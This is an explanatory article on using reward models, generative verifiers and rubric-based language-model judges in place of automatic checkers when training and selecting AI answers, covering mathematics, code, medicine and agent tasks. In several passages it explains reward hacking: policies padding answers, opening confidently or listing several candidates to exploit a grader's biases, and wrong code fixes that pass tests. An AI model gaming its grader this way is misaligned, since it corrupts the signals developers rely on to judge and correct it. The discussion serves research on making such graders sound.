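# Learned reward models and language-model judges as substitutes for automatic verifiers

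## Automatic verifiers and why most tasks lack one

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word of human-written text. Developers then train it further by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can do the scoring. No program can reliably tell a good medical answer, essay or research plan from a bad one, so developers have begun to use a second model as the grader for such work. The grader may be a *reward model*, which outputs a number for each answer, or a *judge*, a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. Researchers disagree about how well these graders can substitute for a program.

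### Two ways to use a score

The *policy* is the model whose answers are scored. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A *reward* is the number a grader gives to one answer.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses rewards to change the policy itself. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The training procedure drew 16 answers to each question and compared them. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The procedure subtracts the group's average (0.25) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43). Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58,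 and the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer accordingly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the differences are zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the policy.

*Best-of-n* draws n answers to a question from an unchanged policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman et al., 2026) describes a version in which the scorer is a reward model trained on answers whose correctness is already known. RL uses a lot of compute once, while best-of-n uses n times the compute of a single answer on every question for as long as the system is in use.

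### What an automatic verifier does

An *automatic verifier* is a program that decides whether an answer is right. It may compare the last line of a solution with a known result, or run code against unit tests, small programs that each give the code an input and check the output. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof. In chess or Go, the rules determine who has won. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for RL that uses a checking function instead of a reward model.

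Automatic verifiers are attractive because they can check answers at a large scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, about 5.3 million in total, and nobody had to read them. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that practised on about 80 million formal statements, with Lean checking each attempted proof or disproof.

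Best-of-n sampling benefits from a verifier in the same way. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a 2024 model up to 250 attempts at each of several real software bugs. A single attempt per bug fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts, 56% of the bugs had at least one fix that passed the project's tests. Because the tests identify the passing fix, a developer could get the full improvement.

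A verifier may be available in training but not in use, as when a model trained on mathematics exercises with known answers is given a new problem by a user. Brown and colleagues therefore count word problems among the tasks without an automatic verifier, while code can still be checked with tests and formal proofs with a proof checker.

Programs can also make mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reserves the term "oracle" for verifiers such as proof checkers, which never accept a wrong answer, and classes both unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically equal to the correct one. In another study it covers,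 an automated attacker found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled software tasks. Programs and judges therefore differ in degree, but the difference can be large. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced no false acceptances, while a language model doing the same job had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%.

### What goes missing in medicine, writing and research

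When a parent asks a chatbot about a two-year-old with a high fever, a good reply might open with questions about the child's breathing and drinking, or it might list the warning signs at once. Both are defensible, so there is no answer key to check a reply against. The reply also has to be accurate, clear to a frightened reader, and cautious without sending every family to hospital, and it can do well on one of these and badly on another. The quality of the advice may become clear only days later, if anyone follows up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, argues more generally that verifiable rewards capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

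Some clinical tasks end in an action that a program can mark right or wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that even in these tasks, a verifier that scores only the last action can reward a policy that reached the correct answer by a procedure that would fail on a slightly different patient.

A program can measure an essay's length or check for a required word, but these features aren't what makes an essay worth reading. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimized for open-ended writing without a proper verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, now widely known as "AI slop". The only sure way to check a research plan is to carry out the research.

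Whether a task suits RL depends on how easily an answer can be checked. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, an essay on where RL might spread, Helen Toner argues that having a definite answer is the wrong criterion. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet a list of constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy.

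People can check answers, but only a limited number. A physician who spent two minutes on each of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would need about 89 years of full-time work. Human labels can be too expensive even for research on this problem. To measure how training against a reward model goes wrong, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

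### The substitutes

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark the better one in each pair, and train the model to give it the higher score. Guo and colleagues used 66,000 such pairs for the final version of DeepSeek-R1. Another language model marked the better answers, judging each pair four times.

A *generative verifier* is a judge that writes out an analysis of the answer before giving a verdict. It can work through a calculation or look for a contradiction in writing, which a model that outputs only a number cannot do.

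A judge with a *rubric* scores a reply against a list of criteria written for that question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. For the feverish child, the criteria might be "names the signs that call for emergency care" (5 points), "asks about fluids" (3) and "avoids jargon" (2). A reply that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10.

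### What a judge's mistakes cost

Suppose a policy answers a type of question correctly 10% of the time, and best-of-n draws 20 answers. With a perfect verifier, the search fails only if all 20 are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. The system therefore returns a correct answer about 88% of the time.

Suppose a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones replaces the verifier, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. A single draw is right and accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones, which cancels the judge's nine-to-one preference for right ones, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong. The judge accepts at least one of 20 draws about 98% of the time, so the system returns a right answer about 49% of the time.

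Iyengar (2026) proves the general formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If *a* is the chance that a draw is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, the success rate with *n* draws is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). The second factor approaches 1 as *n* grows, so the success rate rises towards a ceiling of a/s, which in this case is 0.09/0.18, or 50%.

| Answers drawn (n) | Right answer returned, perfect verifier | Judge accepts at least one answer | Right answer returned, judge |
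|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 63% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 98% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Only a better judge or a better policy raises the ceiling, and false acceptances matter far more than false rejections. If the judge accepted every right answer but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling would rise only to 53%. If it still rejected 10% of right answers but accepted only 1% of wrong ones, the ceiling would rise to 91%. Harder questions lower the ceiling. With the original judge and a policy that is right 1% of the time, it is 8%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a matching pattern in mathematics, where an answer that passed an imperfect verifier only after many failures was more likely to be a false acceptance.

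A wrong answer can also do harm, in which case even 50% overstates the system's value. If the harm equals the benefit of a right answer, the example's judge yields a net gain of zero at every n. If the harm is greater, as it easily might be in medicine, the best number of draws is zero. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar effect with unit tests on programming exercises, where the best number of attempts was often below 10 once wrong code carried a penalty.

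The formula assumes that the judge accepts or rejects each answer and that the system picks at random among the accepted ones. Many real judges instead give graded scores, and the system takes the highest-scoring answer. Iyengar shows that the ceiling is then the share of right answers at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. In practice such ceilings can be low. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on a set of mathematics word problems. At least one answer was right for 98.44% of the problems, but reward models and majority votes, the usual ways of choosing, picked a right answer for about 41%, barely more than with 100 draws.

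The same judge does less harm in RL, provided its errors are random. A right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still pushes towards right answers. Gupta and Joshi give the factor by which random errors weaken this push as one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.8 here. But if the judge accepts any wrong answer that has some feature the policy can produce, such as a confident opening line, wrong answers with that feature earn as much as right ones. Training then produces more of them, and the rate of false acceptances rises above 10%.

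### Training score and reference score

The last two columns of the table measure different things. The *training score* is whatever best-of-n or RL optimizes, here the judge's acceptance. The *reference score* is a better measure of quality, used only to check the optimization. At n = 20, the example has a training score of 98% and a reference score of 49%.

The reference score usually comes from another model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of RL with rubrics, grades the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". The reference score can therefore also be wrong, and comparing the two scores will miss errors that both judges make.

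*Reward hacking* means raising the training score by exploiting its errors, without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, where the bias includes favoring long or flattering answers. Hacking then occurs when optimization raises the bias term. Guo and colleagues found that longer training against their reward model could lead to hacking, and used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's RL.

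*Overoptimization* is the stage at which the training score still rises while the reference score falls. Hacking can begin earlier. For example, a policy may pad its essays while also improving them, so that both scores rise but the gap between them widens. Overoptimization starts when the padding lowers the reference score more than the improvements raise it. Gao and colleagues observed the reference score rise and then fall under both RL and best-of-n, and plotted it against KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point.

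| Term | Names in the research literature |
|---|---|
| Training score | proxy reward, proxy score |
| Reference score | gold, true, clean or reference reward |
| Reward hacking | the same; some papers measure it as a growing proxy–gold gap |
| Overoptimization | the same; also divergence, or Goodhart's law |

### Where researchers part ways

Some researchers think that a capable language model, given room to reason, can replace the verifier in open-ended fields, so the methods that succeeded in mathematics and code will carry over as judges improve. Advocates of rubrics think a judge can assess something as broad as "good medical advice" reliably if it is broken into enough specific points. Sceptics reply that any fixed judge makes systematic errors and that training will exploit them, however good the judge looks beforehand. Others expect less from judges. They think AI masters the tasks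 that are easy to check first, an idea known as "verifier's law", and that the skills it gains there transfer to other tasks. Toner leans towards this view, guessing that automatic checking will reach some new fields but only a small share of what people want done, and that smaller hand-made training sets will suffice for much of the rest.

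## The case that a language model can do the verifier's work

A mathematician may need weeks to find a proof, while a colleague may need only an afternoon to find an error in it. Researchers who expect language models to replace automatic verifiers rely on this difference. A judge only has to recognize the best answer, not write it, and that would often be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt had succeeded.

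A judge can also do more work to check an answer than the policy did to write it. It can write out its reasoning, look things up, and average its verdicts over many readings of the same answer. Unlike a unit test, it improves with each new generation of language models. This argument doesn't require judges to be reliable already, only that better models and more compute keep reducing their errors, especially false acceptances.

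### Training a judge to write out its checks

For years, developers built verifiers for mathematics by training reward models to classify solutions as right or wrong. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, instead trained a language model to give its verdict as text. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers showed the model a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They used ordinary next-token prediction to train it to continue with "Yes" after right solutions and "No" after wrong ones. A new solution's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Solutions scoring 0.93 and 0.61 would both get a "Yes", but best-of-n can still rank the first above the second.

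A fuller version, GenRM-CoT, writes a step-by-step check before the verdict. ("CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, a model's written reasoning.) To train it, Zhang and colleagues needed many examples of written checks, and they produced them without human authors:

1. They gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model of the time, a problem, a solution to check and a reference solution that reached the right answer.
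2. Gemini wrote a check of each step and a verdict.
3. They kept the check only if the verdict was right.
4. They trained a smaller model to write the check and the verdict, with the reference solution removed from its input.

The reference solution in the first step makes a large difference. A model that guesses gets the verdict right half the time, so filtering by verdict alone lets through many nonsensical checks. Zhang and colleagues also mixed correct solutions into the training text, and found that training the model to solve problems made it better at checking them.

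Since the model can write a different check each time, they had it write 32 and averaged the probabilities of "Yes":

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₂) / 32

If one check mistakenly gives a wrong solution a score of 0.9 while the others give it about 0.1, the average stays near 0.1. Rerunning a classifier doesn't help, because it outputs the same score every time.

One example shows how writing out the reasoning can help a verifier catch an error. In a word problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and charges $8 for the pair. The classifier scored this solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT worked out that the pair should cost $16 and scored it 0.0015.

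The gains in best-of-n were large for 2024. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a judge to pick among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On two exercises in manipulating lists of words, the share rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. The judges for these exercises had trained only on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five and six. A judge trained only on grade-school problems also raised the score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%.

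The written reasoning accounts for only part of this improvement. The classifier also raised the score on elementary mathematics questions from 80.1% to 90.6%, and GenRM-CoT got only half a point more. On college mathematics, the classifier raised the score from 47.6% to 53.0%, and GenRM-CoT reached 56.1%. The written reasoning seems to help more on harder problems. Training also mattered. With the same number of votes, small Gemma models trained to judge beat the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was only prompted to judge.

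The experiment has two limitations. The judge can work without an answer key, but its training labels all came from problems with known answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested only best-of-n, so their results don't show whether a policy trained with RL would learn to deceive even a judge that reasons.

### Judges that compare an answer with a reference

A language-model judge has a much easier job if an expert has already written down the right answer. The reference answer to a law exam question might be "the contract is voidable", and a student might write that the buyer can choose to cancel it. A program that matches words would mark the student wrong, but the judge only has to recognize that the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

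Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used RL with this sort of judge. They found that a rule-based program could check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, because the rest had no single number as the answer, and only 45.4% of the questions from many subjects. Their data comprised 773,000 Chinese school mathematics questions and 638,000 college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The college questions had been multiple-choice, and they deleted the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

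The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. The reward can be that verdict (1 or 0) or a *soft* reward, which is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". An answer given a 60% probability of matching earns 0.6. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to label 160,000 answers that a policy had produced during an earlier round of RL, then trained a model about a tenth the size of Qwen to reproduce those labels.

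The policy answered 15.0% of the college questions correctly before RL. Training with one common RL algorithm and a word-matching program as the grader raised this to 26.3%, and training with the small judge's soft rewards raised it to 30.0%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 58.5% with the word-matching program and 62.9% with the judge. The advantage of soft rewards over yes-or-no rewards depended on the RL algorithm. On the college questions, soft rewards led by 31.2% to 27.3% with one algorithm, but the two were level at about 29% with another.

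When the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, the policy trained with the word-matching program fell from 26.2% to 16.9% on the college questions. With the judge, the score rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The program accepted any answer that contained the reference text, so a policy could earn the reward by listing several candidates. This may explain part of the fall, and in that case the automatic verifier was easier to exploit than the judge.

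The evaluation by Su and colleagues has a serious weakness because Qwen2.5-72B both graded the final tests and marked the answers from which the small judge learned. Any error of Qwen's that the policy exploited would therefore count as progress. Su and colleagues did compare Qwen's marks with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and found agreement above 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but both graders were language models. In the version presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, they also report high agreement with human graders and gains on seven benchmarks unlike the training data, and they report that their much smaller policy beat Qwen2.5-72B itself by 8.6%.

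Reference-answer judges let RL use more kinds of tasks, including exams in medicine or law, but someone must already have written the answers. When a parent asks about a feverish child, many replies are acceptable, and a judge that compares each one with a single reference would penalize most of them.

### Judging without a reference

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, set out to build a judge for any request. What makes an answer good varies from one request to the next, so the judge first writes its own principles for each request, a short list of what matters. It then critiques each answer against those principles and scores it from 1 to 10. This resembles grading by rubric, except that the judge writes the criteria itself each time.

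A preliminary test showed that the quality of the principles matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, picked the better answer 59.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and to 68.0% when these were filtered to those that had led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o did no better with its own principles (75.9%) than without any (76.1%), but its accuracy rose to 77.8% with the filtered ones.

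Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write better principles. The judge first imitated examples of good judging, filtered to remove wrong verdicts and questions that were too easy. It then trained with RL on data in which one answer was already marked as the best, earning +1 if it gave that answer a strictly higher score than all the others and −1 if not. Once people have supplied the labels, a program can make this comparison, so the judge's training has an automatic verifier even when the writing being judged is not checkable. The judge can be no better than the labels, though, and for general requests the labels mostly record which answer people preferred.

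In use, the judge reads the answers several times in shuffled order, and the system adds up the scores. Another small model, trained to recognize sound critiques, guides the vote. More readings improved the verdicts, and Liu and colleagues found that spending compute this way could beat using a larger model (they tested models of up to 671 billion parameters). This supports the advocates' case, because the judge improved as its compute budget grew. But the starting level was low. GPT-4o, the strongest public model that Liu and colleagues listed for comparison, averaged 71.3 out of 100 over four sets of tests. Judges given a reference agree with one another far more closely than this.

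### Why proofs lie in between

When a mathematics problem has a numerical answer, a program can check it, but wrong reasoning can still produce the right number. Many mathematical tasks have no numerical answer. A student asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes is given the conclusion and marked on the argument.

Proofs written in ordinary language, like essays, have no unit tests, and proof checkers such as Lean need the whole argument in a formal language. But mathematicians agree about proofs much more than readers agree about essays. A proof fails if one step doesn't follow, and once somebody points to that step, others can confirm the mistake. Some judgment remains, chiefly over how much detail the author may leave out. Proofs are therefore a good test of whether judges can work without an answer key, because the standard is fairly definite but no program can enforce it.

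Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how DeepSeek trained such a judge and then used it to train a policy. They argue that people can find errors in a proof without seeing a correct one, and that a proof is probably sound if a long search finds no errors in it. They also found that models trained only on final answers were poor judges and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

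A model wrote proofs for 17,503 mathematics competition problems, and human experts marked a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The judge then learned by RL to list the issues in a proof and give a mark. Its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its mark and the expert's, so a mark of 0.5 where the expert gave 1 earned a reward of 0.5.

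Under this reward, a judge that correctly gives a proof 0 is fully rewarded even if the error it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues used analyses graded by experts to train a *meta-verifier*, which reads the judge's analysis and scores whether the reported errors are real and justify the judge's mark. Multiplying the judge's reward by this score raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's marks stayed just as accurate.

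The policy had to write a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and the finished judge scored both to produce the reward. The proof's score counted for 0.76 of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment for 0.24. The table gives the reward assuming the self-assessment is otherwise flawless.

| Judge's mark for the proof | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
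| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a given proof, the policy always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a still higher reward for repairing it. The reward therefore encourages the policy to look for errors before it finishes. The scheme works only to the extent that the judge's marks are right, since a wrong proof that the judge marks 1 earns the full reward when the policy rates it highly.

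As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the marking of these too. The judge analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every reported error. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. This procedure replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with those of experts. The risk is that when the judge misses an error, the proof can get a 1, and the next version of the judge then learns to accept that error.

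Grading by outside experts can show whether this happened, and the results are good. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best using the criticisms. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then graded the winning proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

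That is the best evidence so far that a judge can stand in for a verifier where no program exists, because experts did the final grading. It covers 24 problems, all from competitions, which choose problems with proofs that fit in a few pages. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems is weaker evidence, since DeepSeek's own judge did the grading and the DeepSeek policy had trained against that judge.

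### The reports of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI

OpenAI also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Press accounts that year credited the company's progress on hard-to-check tasks to a "universal verifier", a language model that researches another model's answers in various sources and grades them. These accounts are unconfirmed and contain little technical detail. If they are right, OpenAI used the usual approach of replacing the verifier with a judge that has more compute and more information than the policy. The accounts give no evidence of how well it works outside mathematics.

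Zhang and colleagues list several papers by OpenAI researchers among the forerunners of their method. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers to choose among sampled solutions to word problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) judged solutions one step at a time, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) used human data to train models that criticize code.

OpenAI has also disclosed that, during the RL of several GPT-5-series models, some rewards accidentally scored the models' private reasoning, which its policy forbids. According to SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, one of these rewards scored how useful the model's course of work had been, and another penalized needless requests for confirmation. Usefulness has no answer key, so OpenAI evidently rewards qualities that an exact match cannot check. The news report doesn't identify the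 grader or mention a universal verifier.

### Judging long tasks

Kwok and colleagues study tasks in which an agent takes dozens of steps and the judge has to read the whole record, or *trajectory*. Their method improves an ordinary model's judgments without any training, by changing how the model gives scores.

A judge asked for a mark from 1 to 5 usually reports only the most probable mark. Suppose it gives one trajectory a 90% chance of deserving 5 and a 10% chance of deserving 4, and gives another 60% and 40%. Both receive a 5, but their probability-weighted average marks are 4.9 and 4.6, which breaks the tie. On Terminal-Bench, the ordinary judge tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while averaging produced no ties.

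In one example, two agents had rewritten a slow database query. One agent ran the original query to completion and compared the results, while the other never checked that its version was equivalent. Over 100 readings, the ordinary judge preferred the correct agent 12 times and tied 88 times, so it would have been right about 56 times if a coin toss had settled the ties. With averaged scores on a 20-point scale, the judge improved to 77 correct readings but was still wrong in the other 23.

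The 20-point scale is the first of three refinements. The others are to read each pair of trajectories several times and to replace the question "is this correct?" with narrower ones. For coding, the judge asks separately whether the agent met the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors. The final score is the average over all criteria and readings. Together these raise the judge's accuracy at telling a successful attempt from a failed one, but not by much:

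| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scale, up to 20 levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 readings instead of one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Kwok and colleagues explain why extra readings stop helping. Averaging removes random variation but not any bias that all the readings share, and on the harder examples the readings tend to make the same mistake. More compute can therefore reduce only the random part of a judge's error. Reducing the rest would require better models or better criteria.

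Comparing every attempt with every other takes a lot of computation, because 20 attempts make 190 pairs and each pair needs several readings. Kwok and colleagues start by arranging the attempts in a random ring and comparing only neighbors, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second. This cancels the judge's bias toward one position. They then compare every attempt with the few leaders from that round. With 20 attempts and two leaders, the total is 57 comparisons.

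Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, was used to choose among five attempts by the much stronger GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. The result supports the argument from asymmetry, since a weak judge improved the results of a policy that it could not have matched. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so the judge captured about 38% of the available gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the judge chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and reached 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1% and a perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%, so the judge captured 25% of the available gain. Compared with always using the best of the three models, the gain was 1.4 points, or seven bugs.

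SWE-bench Verified is also a poor measure now. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A judge that picks a correct fix will therefore sometimes be marked wrong, and the "perfect verifier" score partly reflects bad tests. Some frontier models had also seen some of the problems during training.

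In robotics, a judge compares two videos of a robot attempting the same instruction and picks the one in which the robot got further. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that an open model with no robotics training chose correctly on 87.4% of 500 pairs. The same model reached 70.8% when it gave ordinary marks, and the best reward model trained specifically on robot data reached 81.4%.

The medical test was MedAgentBench, in which an agent retrieves information and looks up guidelines in a simulated patient-record system. Choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. These are office tasks with a right outcome, so the improvement is little evidence of whether a judge could grade the advice given to a patient.

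Kwok and colleagues also used the scores in RL. When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the policy learns nothing from an automatic verifier, but a judge can still identify the answer with the best reasoning. Adding the judge's score to the usual reward let a policy reach the same accuracy on competition mathematics in about 10% fewer training steps. In a simulated robot task, it reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.8 and raised the final success rate from 69% to 76%. But in both experiments the policy was also rewarded for correct answers or completed tasks, which could correct for the judge's mistakes, so the results don't show what happens when the judge's score is the only reward.

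## The case for grading by rubric

Kwok and colleagues got part of their improvement in coding by replacing one broad question, whether the attempt was correct, with three narrow ones. Advocates of rubrics base their whole method on this step. Nobody can check in one go whether a piece of medical advice is good, but a judge can check whether it gives a safe dose or tells a parent when to call an ambulance. If an expert lists enough of these points for a question and weights them by importance, the total score should track the overall quality of the answer. The judge also needs less expertise, because the expert has already supplied it in the list.

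### From shared principles to a rubric for each question

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, brought written criteria into the training of language models. Developers wrote general principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a language model used them to criticize and compare answers. Those comparisons supplied the reward for RL. In 2024 Mu and colleagues used written rules directly as rewards, mainly to make models safer. Shan and Shao, who trace this history, treat a rubric as a more detailed constitution, written for one particular question instead of fixed before developers see any.

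A principle such as "be helpful" covers a question about fever and a question about tax, and for the same reason it gives a judge little to go on with either. HealthBench, whose development OpenAI led, has criteria for each conversation instead. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, describes how its makers built it:

1. Physicians listed types of situation, and language models generated most of the 5,000 conversations from them. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches.
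2. The makers filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency.
3. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each conversation.

HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each has a text, a point value that may be negative, and a mark for whether the reply met it. A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a treatment-planning system.

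The HealthBench Consensus subset has 3,671 conversations and 34 standard criteria that several physicians approved, covering critical behavior such as sending a patient to emergency care. The HealthBench Hard subset has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%. The published score cannot fall below zero, which hides differences between weak models. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), almost every method tested on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters scored exactly zero on the Hard subset, so comparing them required a second score without that floor.

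### From criteria to a reward

Few developers can hire 262 physicians to write grading criteria for a training set. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini instead. The model received a question and a reference answer, and had to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up.

In one of their medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial, and fewer for showing the steps and using the patient's data. It takes off a point for giving the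 full dose without mentioning the risk. A judge that knows no medicine can check whether an answer recommends about 150.

The model that wrote the criteria gave each one a number and a category: essential, important, optional or pitfall. For the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues ignored the numbers and gave every essential criterion a weight of 1.0, important 0.7, optional 0.3 and pitfall 0.9. Precise weights seem not to matter much. In a later test on HealthBench, a policy trained without the categories scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing criteria has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make. Wording may be another cause. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, as things a good reply avoids, but the pitfall in their bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention", which a judge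 could easily mark the wrong way round.

The judge then marks each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, calls the judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that marks them all together may let a good impression on one affect its marks on the others. The judge can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion.

Splitting a question into parts doesn't remove the need for judgment, since some of the parts are themselves hard to judge. On 819 marks for students' answers in a college chemistry exam, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when it first saw five graded examples. In a test on research reports, two judges from different companies gave the same mark on 78.5% of the criteria. They disagreed on about 14–15% of the criteria that concerned listing items or depth, but on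 27.9% of those that concerned critical analysis.

Splitting a grade into rubric items can still help when some marks are wrong, because the errors partly cancel. If a judge gets 20% of marks wrong at random, a score based on one yes-or-no mark has a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 0.13 for the average of ten equally weighted marks. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the marks share.

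Finally, the marks become a single number:

reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

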